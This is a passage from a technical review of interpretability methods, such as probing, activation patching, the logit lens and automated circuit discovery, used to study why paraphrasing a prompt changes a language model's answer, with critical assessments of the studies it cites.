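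The probe's poor performance on paraphrases seems at least as likely to come from a change in the fine-tuned versions as from the change in wording. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment and acknowledges that the versions in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings. Fine-tuning itself changes hidden states in detectable ways. In a control experiment, a probe could tell apart two versions fine-tuned on random data, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. If the main probe had partly learned differences specific to one pair of versions, it would do badly on a new pair whatever the wording. This explanation is uncertain because the control probe's direction overlapped very little with the main probe's. Running the original questions through the versions from the paraphrase test would help settle it.

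Cho and colleagues report a much better result for paraphrased answers, but their paraphrases barely changed the wording. They trained a probe for Qwen2-7B on the original answers to some TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on five variants of the answers to other questions. The AUC was 0.926, close to the 0.94 they report for this model without any rewording. One of the five variants was the original answer, and the other four only added an opening such as "To be precise," or "Simply put,". The answer's own words stayed the same, including the last token, whose hidden state the probe uses. The experiment shows that a short prefix lowers the AUC only slightly, but not what happens when the words or the sentence structure change.

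### Text-only baselines

A *text-only baseline* is a classifier that uses only the text, not the model's hidden states. The usual kind is a *bag of words*, which counts the words in each text, ignores most or all of their order, gives rarer words more weight and feeds the counts into a logistic regression. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both a text-only baseline and always choosing the most common class.

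Some probes with high scores do little better than word counts. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts alone detected sycophantic responses with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97, and the probes scored only 0.01 to 0.08 higher. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a text described with 63.6% accuracy. Guessing would give 10%, but word counts reached 54.6%. The gap can be larger where the meaning depends on how words combine. For sentiment, where "not bad" is positive, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.97 for a method based on hidden states and 0.83 for word counts.

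Baselines are most informative on items whose words point to the wrong answer. Choo, Song and colleagues therefore wrote 220 deliberately misleading requests for *Structured but Silent* (2026). Their probes classify requests to an AI assistant by whether they need outside information, whether they need any calculation or other processing, and whether they ask the assistant to change something, for example by making a booking. In one request, the user cites a report titled "Current Stock", says how many cables it lists and asks for that number. The title suggests the assistant has to look up live data, but the answer is already in the request.

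Joint accuracy, which requires all three properties to be right, was as follows for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Bag of words | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% |

Sentence embeddings are vectors from a separate, smaller model. Probes for three other models scored between 58% and 62% on the misleading requests. This is better evidence that the hidden states contain something beyond word counts than a high score on ordinary requests would be. But the probe lost a third of its accuracy, so misleading words affected it too. The misleading requests weren't paraphrases of the ordinary ones, so some of that loss may have occurred because they were harder. Probes for harmful inputs also generalise poorly to new datasets, and *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found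 that simple word-count classifiers do about as well as the probes on familiar data.

A probe can beat a bag-of-words baseline without having found abstract structure, because hidden states also carry surface information that word counts leave out, such as word order. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares an authorship probe with tougher baselines, which include short character sequences, 14 statistics such as text length and punctuation, and the average of the token vectors before the first layer. A good baseline for subject-verb agreement would have to include the nearest-noun cue, since a probe that had learned only that cue could easily beat word counts.

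### Retraining, new kinds of paraphrase and intervention

If a probe trained on one wording fails on another, it can be trained on several. All versions of a question must then be in the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the probe can score well by matching a test item to a near-copy from training. Zolfaghari ran into a related problem when almost identical hidden states in both sets pushed a control probe's AUC close to 1.

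A stricter test also leaves one type of paraphrase out of training. Researchers could, for example, train a probe on synonyms and passive sentences, then test it on questions with a different structure. If the probe succeeds, it can't have done so by learning each type of wording separately. Cho and colleagues did something similar with datasets, training on three and testing on a fourth. The average AUC for Qwen2-7B rose to 0.91, from 0.66 for a probe trained on TruthfulQA alone. For Mistral 7B it rose from 0.39 to 0.81, but for GPT-2 it stayed at 0.50. Haller and colleagues trained and tested on one kind of alteration at a time, and Zolfaghari tested three kinds of paraphrase without retraining, so neither study shows whether a probe trained on some types of paraphrase works on a type left out of training.

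Suppose that a probe trained on the original wording fails on a paraphrase. Researchers can then compare a retrained probe with the model's own answer:

| Retrained probe | Model's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Right | The first probe relied on wording |
| Succeeds | Wrong | The information is present, but the model doesn't use it properly |
| Fails | Right | The information is in another layer, position or form |
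| Fails | Wrong | The model may have lost the information |

The last explanation is the least certain, because the information could be elsewhere, as in the row above. The second explanation applies to a flip only if the retrained probe also beats a text-only baseline, since the probe may otherwise have found a new surface cue.

Even then, a probe can't show whether the model uses the information. Testing that requires a causal intervention, such as shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction to see if the answer changes. When Ying and colleagues tried this, shifting along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers. Shifting along the direction shared by all kinds made its performance slightly worse, although that direction was the better predictor across different kinds of statement.

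## Tracing a changed answer by swapping activations

Activation patching is a causal intervention well suited to cases where rewording a prompt makes a correct answer wrong. Because the model answered the original prompt correctly, researchers can copy activations from that run into the failed one and see which ones restore the right answer.

### Three runs of the same model

Suppose a model correctly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", but continues "The cabinet keys" with "is". Patching then takes three runs:

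1. In the *original run* (usually called the "clean run"), the model processes "The keys to the cabinet" and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the *reworded run* (the "corrupted run"), it processes "The cabinet keys" and gets the verb wrong.
3. In the *patched run*, it processes "The cabinet keys" again, but the researchers overwrite one activation, such as the hidden state of "keys" at layer 10, with the saved one. The later layers then work as usual.

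They repeat the third run for each layer, position or component they want to test. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) measures the result as the share of the lost performance that the patch restores:

restored = (patched − reworded) / (original − reworded)

Each term is the model's performance in that run, for example the score of "are" minus the score of "is". If this difference is +3 in the original run, −2 in the reworded run and −0.5 in the patched run, the patch has restored 1.5 of the 5 points lost, or 30%. The model still answers "is", so counting right answers would miss the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend score differences for exploratory work. They also warn that a patch can raise the difference just by damaging the model, since damage tends to lower the score of whichever answer was ahead.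 *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure and of corrupted prompt can change the results.

Patching can be done in either direction. *Restoring* (or "denoising") copies original activations into the reworded run and shows which of them are sufficient to bring back the right answer. *Corrupting* (or "noising") copies reworded activations into the original run and shows which original activations are necessary for the right answer. The two can give different results. If the right answer requires two heads, restoring only one doesn't bring it back, but corrupting either one makes the answer wrong. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings the right answer back, but corrupting one has no effect because the other is still enough.

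Patching only finds the parts of a model that process the difference between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds the parts that handle the language. When a rewording changes the answer, the prompts differ in wording but not in meaning, so a successful patch may just undo the rewording, especially in an early layer, without showing what went wrong afterwards. A patched hidden state also includes everything that earlier layers added to it, so the fault need not have begun in the layer where the patch works.

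### Prompts of different lengths

Copying activations is simple when both prompts have the same number of tokens and only one word differs. But rewording often changes the length or the order, and an added word shifts every token after it. Even "$5" and "5 dollars", which may both be two tokens, don't line up, so copying by position would put the hidden state of "$" at the position of "5".

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, avoided the problem by patching only the last position of the prompt, which every prompt has. They asked four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to rate their agreement with political statements from 1 to 7, and reworded the statements, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. For Gemma-3-4B, rewrites that kept the meaning shifted the answer by 0.63 to 1.23 points on average,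 more than the 0.24 to 0.42 points of random variation between samples. Patching restored the original answers best in the middle and late layers.

That last result is partly guaranteed, because the model computes its next token from the final layer's hidden state at this position. Copying that state always fully restores the original answer, whatever caused the change. Patching only the last position also misses anything earlier at other tokens. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) patched prompts that pair an active sentence with its passive version, such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". The patch worked at the subject ("linguist") in early layers and at the last token in late layers.

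The software library *reward-lens* (2026) instead cuts the longer run to the length of the shorter one and copies activations position by position. This is safe up to the first word that differs, but an insertion misaligns the tokens after it. Matching tokens by their role in the sentence takes more work but makes more sense for paraphrases.

Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reordering*, used a similar method on arithmetic word problems in Hindi and Malayalam, two languages with fairly free word order. They shuffled the phrases within each sentence, which lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the Hindi problems from 76.3% to 61.8% with a basic prompt. They then took 65 Hindi and 67 Malayalam flips for which another model had judged the meaning unchanged, sorted the tokens into nine categories and patched one category at a time. Patches between layers 5 and 25 restored the most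 answers per token. Phrases that join a quantity to a thing, such as "three cups of chicken feed", restored more answers than any other category. This fits the most common error in the Hindi problems, attaching a number to the wrong person or object. But these phrases are long, and the comparison between categories doesn't adjust for length, so patching them may work better partly because it brings back more of the original text.

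### The logit lens and ablation

The *logit lens* is a way of reading a prediction from a layer before the last. It multiplies the hidden state at layer ℓ by the matrix W that the model normally uses only at the end:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W h(ℓ))

The logit lens shows the prediction the model would make if it stopped at a given layer. Comparing the original and reworded runs layer by layer shows where their predictions start to differ. It doesn't show where the cause is, since a hidden state can contain a difference that only later layers turn into a different word. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) used the logit lens on a Llama model and found extreme differences in the late layers, but patching showed that the middle layers already had a substantial effect on the output.

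*Ablation* removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it with one from another run. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. Both are less precise than patching because they remove everything the component was doing. Zero ablation can also push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. When a head is ablated, other heads may compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect.

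### Flips on arithmetic problems

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, combined all three methods to look for the causes of flips. They made 677 pairs, each with an original problem from GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and a reworded version. They changed the characters' names in 341 pairs and the format of numbers in the other 336, for example from "60%" to "60 percent". They then tested three older open models and applied patching to the first 60 flips from each.

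| Model | Flips, names | Flips, numbers | Flips, all pairs | Restored by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 |

The flip rates for names are hard to interpret because Han and colleagues counted only answers that changed from right to wrong. Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem in either wording, and the two attempts are independent. The chance of such a flip is then p(1 − p), which can be as high as 25% even though rewording doesn't change average accuracy. Han and colleagues took the model's most probable next token, which removes random sampling, but a small change in a prompt can still change the answer in either direction when two tokens are almost equally probable. The flip rates for names are below 25% for Llama and Qwen, and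 only slightly above it for Mistral. Counting the answers that changed from wrong to right as well would show whether new names lower accuracy.

The rates for number formats are too high to explain this way, so those changes must have lowered the measured accuracy. The drop is surprisingly large. Since every flip starts from a correct answer, Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the original problems in this group and at most 36.9% of the reworded ones. Part of the drop might come from the scoring. A model that has just read "5 dollars" could write its answer as "18 dollars" instead of "$18", and a strict comparison might mark that wrong. Han and colleagues don't report accuracy on the original problems or describe how they handled units.

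With the logit lens, they found that the top prediction changed earlier in flipped pairs than in the others, on average at layer 9.1 instead of 11.6 for Mistral, 13.0 instead of 14.7 for Llama, and 17.2 instead of 19.5 for Qwen. They didn't separate this result by type of rewording. Number changes caused most of the flips, so if number changes also make predictions diverge earlier in general, they could produce this gap even if early divergence is unrelated to failure.

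Han and colleagues also introduced a measure of whether a difference between the two runs keeps growing, the *Cascading Amplification Index* (CAI):

CAI = (1 / (L − ℓ₀)) Σ 1[Δ(ℓ+1) > Δ(ℓ)], for ℓ from ℓ₀ to L − 1

Here L is the last layer and ℓ₀ is the first layer at which the top predictions differ. Δ(ℓ) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence at layer ℓ, which measures how far apart the two logit-lens probability distributions are. The bracket equals 1 if the divergence grows from one layer to the next and 0 otherwise. For example, if the top predictions first differ at layer 10 of 30 and the divergence grows in 12 of the 20 remaining steps, the CAI is 12/20 = 0.6.

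| Model | CAI, flipped | CAI, not flipped | AUC of CAI | AUC of first divergence layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.616 | 0.545 | 0.679 | 0.579 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.548 | 0.511 | 0.593 | 0.540 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.500 | 0.472 | 0.560 | 0.605 |

Flipped pairs had a higher CAI than stable pairs in all three models, but the two groups overlap a lot, and the best AUC was only 0.679. One likely reason is that the index ignores the size of each increase. For Mistral, the average divergence of flipped pairs was about 1.7 times that of stable pairs at layer 4 and 9.9 times at the last layer, while the CAI was 0.616 for flipped pairs and 0.545 for stable ones, a much smaller difference. The index also cannot be compared between models, since Mistral's stable pairs score higher than Qwen's flipped ones. Because it requires both complete runs, it is available only after the model has begun its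 answer, which makes it more useful for describing failures than for predicting them.

### Why did patching restore nothing in Qwen?

Patching at a very early layer should restore the correct answer in almost every case where the rewording changed it. All effects of the rewording start at the tokens that differ. If researchers replace the hidden states of all those tokens right after the first layer with those from the original prompt, almost nothing of the reworded prompt remains, and the model is known to answer the original correctly.

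Han and colleagues say the figures for Mistral and Qwen are low because the effect of the rewording spreads through redundant pathways. This could explain why patches fail in the middle and late layers, but not why they fail in the earliest layers, because all of the pathways start from the patched tokens.

A problem with the procedure seems more likely. Changing the format of a number can alter the length or order of the tokens, and Han and colleagues don't explain how they matched positions when this happened. The three models also split text into tokens differently, so mismatches could affect some models more than others. Mismatches probably aren't the whole explanation, though, because the averages in the appendix imply that about 15 of Qwen's 60 flips came from name changes, and some of those must have replaced a name with another of the same length.

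They may also have patched the wrong positions. According to their formula, they patched the positions where the two runs diverge, but they also say their analysis focuses on the answer token's position. A patch at the end of the prompt does little in early layers, because the relevant information hasn't reached that position yet. In late layers it mostly affects the next token, but the models may write several lines of working before the answer.

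The same argument makes the Llama result less impressive. Han and colleagues take 43 restored answers out of 60 as evidence that Llama's failures pass through a "narrow bottleneck". But any patch that gives the model back the original words would have this effect, and in the first layers it should restore nearly all 60. A patch at a few positions in a middle layer would be evidence for a bottleneck if it worked and patches of similar size elsewhere didn't. A simple first check would be to replace every hidden state after the first layer, in pairs of equal length, and confirm that the right answer returns.

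### Three types of failure or three models?

From these results Han and colleagues derive three types of failure:

| Type | Restored by patching | Ablation that restores more answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localized | over 50% | (not used) | Llama |
| Distributed | under 10% | attention | Mistral |
| Entangled | under 10% | MLP | Qwen |

Each type is represented by only one model, so the data can't distinguish a type of failure from a peculiarity of that model. The labels also apply to whole models, even though patching failed on 17 of Llama's 60 flips and worked on 3 of Mistral's. A model would have no type if patching worked on between 10% and 50% of its flips.

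The distinction between distributed and entangled failures depends on ablation. Han and colleagues set the output of the attention heads to zero one layer at a time, then did the same with the MLP blocks. If the model then gave the right answer, they concluded that the removed part had contributed to the failure. For Mistral, removing attention in at least one layer restored 27 of 60 answers, and removing an MLP block restored 21. For Qwen the figures were 24 and 29. These differences of five or six answers could easily be due to chance.

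The totals could also be largely due to chance, because each flip gets so many attempts. If removing the attention from one of Mistral's 32 layers had just a 2% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one of the 32 attempts would succeed for 1 − 0.98³² = 48% of flips, slightly more than the 45% that Han and colleagues found. Luck is plausible because the model can solve all of these problems in another wording, so a small disturbance may be enough to restore the right answer. A useful control would be to remove the same layers on reworded problems that the model got right. If this broke right answers about as often as it fixed wrong ones, the ablations would mostly be changing uncertain answers at random. Luck is a weaker explanation for Llama's results, since removing an MLP block fixed the answer in about five layers per flip on average. But if so many different layers can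 each fix the answer, the failure doesn't look very localized.

Han and colleagues then tried to repair the models in three ways. Retraining a few layers chosen from the earlier results fixed 11.3% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 4.9% of Mistral's. Adding a *steering vector*, here the average difference between the hidden states of original and reworded problems, fixed 12.2%, 7.2% and 5.2%. Directly editing the weights of Qwen's MLP blocks made the results slightly worse.

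They consider the taxonomy confirmed because the model with localized failures was the easiest to repair, as they had predicted. With three models, that prediction had a one in three chance of being right by luck. The repairs also fixed few failures in any model, and there was no comparison, such as a random vector of the same size, to show how many of those fixes came from the method itself. The study gives good evidence that number formats can change these models' answers and some evidence that the three models respond differently to interventions, but it doesn't establish why the answers change.

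### Heads that name the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that the model has the right mechanism for a task, but some prompts activate it too weakly. They studied 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite, in models from three families. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some prompts gave an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") and others gave only examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). On opposites, a related Llama model was up to four times as accurate with some prompts as with others.

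Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of single attention heads and noticed that some heads produce words for the task itself. On both of the prompts about Japan, for example, head 25 in layer 16 produces "cities". They call these *lexical task heads* and identify them as follows:

1. Write a list of words that describe the task, such as "city" and "capital".
2. For each prompt, find the ten tokens that the head's output favours most.
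3. Count a match if at least one of the ten is on the list.
4. Keep the head for a style of prompt if it matches on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

On prompts that the model answered correctly, instructions and examples shared on average 73% of their lexical task heads. A head that produces "cities" after "The capital city of Japan is" might be copying a word from the prompt, but the examples about England and Korea never mention cities, so copying would not explain the same output there.

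The 73% may overstate how much the mechanisms have in common, since the same word list is used to select heads for both styles. A head that helps with the task without naming it can't appear in either set. The criterion is also lenient, although word lists from three other language models yielded similar heads.

Overlap alone doesn't show that the heads do the same job, so Yang and colleagues also used patching. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task and inserted the averages into a prompt that gives no task, such as "Japan:". Averaging removes the answer to each question but keeps what the prompts have in common. Using only the last token also avoided the problem of matching positions. When they multiplied the averages by a scaling factor, the model did the task more often, and averages from instructions and from examples had similar effects. Averages from the same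 heads on a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have this effect. This is good evidence that instructions and examples produce a shared task signal. Patching restored about 10% to 90% of the performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks most of the mechanism must be elsewhere.

### Is the signal too weak when the model fails?

Yang and colleagues found that prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads than prompts that failed, and that the heads' outputs were larger. Adding examples to a prompt increased both accuracy and the number or strength of these heads in 14 of the 17 tasks. That correlation alone is weak evidence that the heads improved accuracy, because more examples probably strengthen many other signals too.

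Yang and colleagues ran a more direct test by trying to repair failed prompts. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages from successful prompts and scaled them up, which fixed some of the failures. The change also made another group of heads, which produce the answer, favour the right answer more. So the task signal seems to guide the search for the answer.

This shows that a stronger signal can fix a failure, but not that a weak signal caused it, because the stronger signal could be compensating for a fault elsewhere in the model. It would be more convincing if the average signal from successful prompts fixed the failure without scaling. Scaling can also damage the output. In an experiment on code, strengthening the heads for Python made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, but strengthening them too much made it repeat the word "Python".

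Some failures may occur because a prompt activates a competing task. One prompt was "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended answer was the product's maker, "Dodge", but North Korea is also a country, and the model answered "America". Compared with clearer examples, such prompts activated the attention heads for "company" less and those for "country" more. In another test, the model had to pick the even number from a pair. Its accuracy was 94% when the examples were clear and 0% when the even number in each example also came first.

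These cases are not flips in the sense used here. A model that picks the first number hasn't made a mistake if that rule fits all of the examples, and replacing a clear example with an ambiguous one changes the information in the prompt. The different wordings of a single instruction are closer to paraphrases. Yang and colleagues used at least five wordings for each task, such as "The antonym of push is" and a question asking for the opposite of "push". Comparing the heads' strength only between such wordings, on the same word, would test their explanation for flips more directly.

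### Function vectors and the heads that two prompt styles share

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that instructions and examples mostly use different heads. Their method builds a *function vector*, a single vector that makes a model perform a task when added to its hidden state:

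1. Average each head's output at the last token over prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Take an uninformative prompt, such as a list of examples with the answers shuffled.
3. Insert one head's average into this prompt and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Choose the 20 heads with the largest effects and add up their averages.

For instructions, the uninformative prompt was either unrelated text of similar length and probability or an instruction for another task. Adding the resulting vectors about a third of the way through the model raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

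Of the 20 heads chosen for each style, the two styles shared seven in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap in Llama-3.1-8B is low, with a Jaccard index of 4/36, or 0.11, but two random sets of 20 from its 1,024 heads would share only about 0.4 of a head on average. By this measure, the mechanisms are mostly separate but clearly related. The fixed cutoff also exaggerates the separation, because a head that ranks 15th for examples and 25th for instructions counts as not shared.

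Heads chosen with instructions worked fairly well for building a vector from examples, but heads chosen with examples worked less well for building one from instructions. Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding one, which might mean they carry different information. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

Both studies can be right, because they select heads by different criteria. Davidson and colleagues choose the heads with the largest effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues choose heads whose output names the task. When Yang and colleagues compared their heads with the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two sets had little in common. Davidson and colleagues note that they can't rule out a shared representation that their method missed, and Yang and colleagues' lexical task heads look like one. The function vectors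 may also account for some of the performance that the lexical task heads don't restore.

Neither account of task signals explains the arithmetic flips very well. A new name or "60 percent" instead of "60%" leaves the task the same, so it's unclear why the task signal should weaken. Yang and colleagues also studied tasks that can be described in a word or two, unlike a problem with several steps. The Hindi and Malayalam results suggest instead that the model represents the task correctly but not what each number refers to. Researchers could test both explanations on the same flips by patching in the task signal alone, then the hidden states of the quantities alone, and comparing how many right answers each restores.

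## Comparing circuits found under different wordings

Patching a component can restore the right answer, but it doesn't show which other components it works with. To find the whole mechanism, researchers look for a circuit. If a model gets "The keys to the cabinet" right and "The cabinet keys" wrong, they can find a circuit for each phrasing and compare the two. But automated searches often return different circuits even when there is no sign that the model is working differently.

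### How automated circuit discovery works

The search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from one component to a later one if the later one's input includes what the first added to the hidden states. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) searches five models from the Pythia family. Their graphs range from 1,324 edges for the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to 80,581 for the largest, with 1.4 billion.

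The search also needs pairs of prompts that call for different answers, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". The second prompt, called the corrupted prompt, supplies replacement activations. Unlike a paraphrase, it is meant to change the answer.

A method called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) tests the edges one at a time:

1. Take an edge and replace the activation that flows along it with the one from the corrupted prompt.
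2. Measure how far the prediction now is from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ.
3. If the replacement increased the divergence by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Move on to the next edge. The edges that remain at the end are the circuit.

Each removal raises the divergence only slightly, but the increases add up. For Pythia-70m, Bayat Makou and colleagues set τ at about 0.0016. ACDC removed two thirds of the edges, and the divergence reached 0.24.

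Which edges ACDC keeps can also depend on chance. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC will keep only one, and a slight change in the data may determine which.

ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for each edge. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass:

score(e) = (original activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

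The gradient here is the rate at which the output measure changes with the activation on edge e. It describes the effect of a tiny change, so it can be misleading when the two activations are far apart. A refinement called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") therefore moves the input from the corrupted to the original prompt in K small steps and averages the gradients. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that this gives every step the same weight, even if the activation hardly changes in some of them. Their own method, CEAP, corrects the weights. For a single number a in the activation, the two scores are:

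EAP-IG = (total change in a / K) × Σ gradient at step k

CEAP = Σ (gradient at step k × change in a during step k)

Suppose there are two steps. The gradient is 4 during the first, when a doesn't change, and 1 during the second, when a rises by 1. EAP-IG scores the edge (1/2) × (4 + 1) = 2.5, while CEAP scores it 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. EAP-IG's score is higher because it counts the output's sensitivity to the edge during the first step, even though a didn't change then. In tests on resampled data, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

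Researchers using gradient methods usually keep the edges with the largest absolute scores and have to choose how many to keep, while those using ACDC have to choose the threshold τ. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values of τ for each model and considered only those for which no other value gave a circuit both smaller and closer to the full model.

### Measuring faithfulness

To check a circuit, researchers replace the activations on all the edges outside it with corrupted ones and see how much of the behaviour is left. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, who compared discovery methods on a common benchmark, define faithfulness as

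f = (m(circuit) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅))

where m is a score difference between two answers, such as "are" minus "is", and ∅ is the model with every edge corrupted. As with the share of performance that a patch restores, 100% means a full match with the original. Faithfulness can exceed 100%, because a circuit may leave out components that push towards the wrong answer. The benchmark therefore has one measure for how well circuits do the task and another for how closely they match the full model, and different methods came out ahead on each.

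Faithfulness, f, can be meaningless for a single prompt. Wu and colleagues describe an agreement prompt for which the error, |1 − f|, was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 with a larger one. Such values mostly occur when corrupting the prompt barely changes the full model's output, so the denominator of f is close to zero. This is a problem for studying flips, because corrupting a reworded prompt that the model gets wrong may also have little effect.

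Researchers also differ in which edges they keep when testing a circuit. In a strict, *edge-level* test, only the selected edges carry their original activations. In a *source-level* test, a component with at least one selected edge keeps all of its outgoing edges, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two tests on the edges common to all the conditions they studied. Accuracy was higher under the source-level test, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%. A source-level test can therefore give near-perfect accuracy even when the circuit is incomplete.

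### How much do circuits vary by chance?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, which should therefore come with a margin of error. They first measured the effects of single edges in GPT-2 small exactly, instead of estimating them from gradients. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half the mean effect. With EAP's gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

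They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models. When they resampled the prompts with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, two circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.561. With paraphrased prompts, the average was 0.799. These averages suggest that paraphrasing changes circuits less than resampling does, although Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of this study for the claim that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically.

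Some of the difference between the two averages could come from the tasks they cover, though. The paraphrase average leaves out subject-verb agreement, because Méloux and colleagues considered those prompts too simple to paraphrase, while the resampling average includes it.

Search settings matter at least as much as the data. On a task about choosing a later year, one version of EAP-IG gave a circuit of 28 edges for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Yet their answers differed from the full model's at similar rates, 19% and 20%.

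Méloux and colleagues give two possible reasons for such results. The estimates may be noisy, in which case more data or better methods would help. Alternatively, several circuits may explain the behaviour equally well, in which case even unlimited data wouldn't identify a single circuit. Their experiments measure the instability but can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Ratings and yes-or-no answers

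Changing the answer format is a larger change than rewording a prompt. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studies models that grade texts. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The two formats call for different answers, so this isn't strictly a flip, but the judgement behind them should be the same.

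The researchers used a version of EAP that also tracks edges between token positions. For five models and five tasks, they looked for one circuit for ratings and another for yes-or-no or similar labels. They call the shared parts the *Latent Evaluator* and the rest *Task Formatters*. For judging grammaticality in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed were in both circuits, 9 were only in the rating circuit and 5 were only in the label circuit. An overlap of 3/17, or 0.18, would usually be evidence of two mostly separate mechanisms.

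Feldhus and colleagues tested this by transferring activations between formats. They recorded the Latent Evaluator's activations on a prompt that deserved a high rating and inserted them into a yes-or-no prompt that the model would otherwise have answered negatively. In Qwen2.5-7B, this made the answer positive in at least 99% of cases on four tasks and in 66% on the fifth. In the other four models, it changed fewer than half of the answers in 16 of the 19 model-task combinations tested.

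Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the models share a stable judgement across formats, which fragile formatting components then turn into inconsistent answers. The Qwen2.5-7B results support the idea of a shared judgement. But they acknowledge that a transfer could also fail because the shared components represent the judgement differently in each format. They attribute the inconsistency to the formatting components partly because shifting a single direction in the shared components still moved the ratings. The experiment also transfers the judgement of a good text into a prompt about a bad one, and doesn't single out the cases that need explaining, where the two formats disagree about the same text.

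Their paraphrase check is more informative about rewording. They traced the rating circuits again after rewording the instruction, for example changing "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." As a baseline, they compared circuits from two random halves of the data. For Qwen2.5-7B on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), the top 200 edges for the original and reworded prompts had a Jaccard overlap of 74.9%. The overlap was 65–70% between the two halves of the data and less than 5% for random edges.

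Feldhus and colleagues call the overlap between halves a ceiling, but a paraphrase can exceed it. The two halves contain different texts, and only half as many, while the reworded prompts contain the same texts as the originals. The other results are also less favourable. With the top 100 edges, for which they report both measures, the overlaps were:

| Model and task | Instruction reworded | Field labels also renamed | Two halves of the data |
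|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammaticality | 67.6% | 50.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 59.6% | 31.6% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inference | 74.0% | 48.2% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammaticality | 56.2% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 59.4% | 45.6% | 77.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, inference | 53.6% | 43.1% | 64.8% |

In four of the six rows, rewording the instruction changed the circuit 8 to 18 points more than resampling did. Renaming labels such as "Premise:" to "Statement A:" lowered the overlap further in every row. So wording probably has some effect of its own on these circuits. Changing the search method had a much larger effect. In a small comparison on ten pairs of inference prompts, the circuits that ACDC and the researchers' usual method found in Qwen2.5-7B shared only about 3% of their edges.

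### Do different templates use different circuits?

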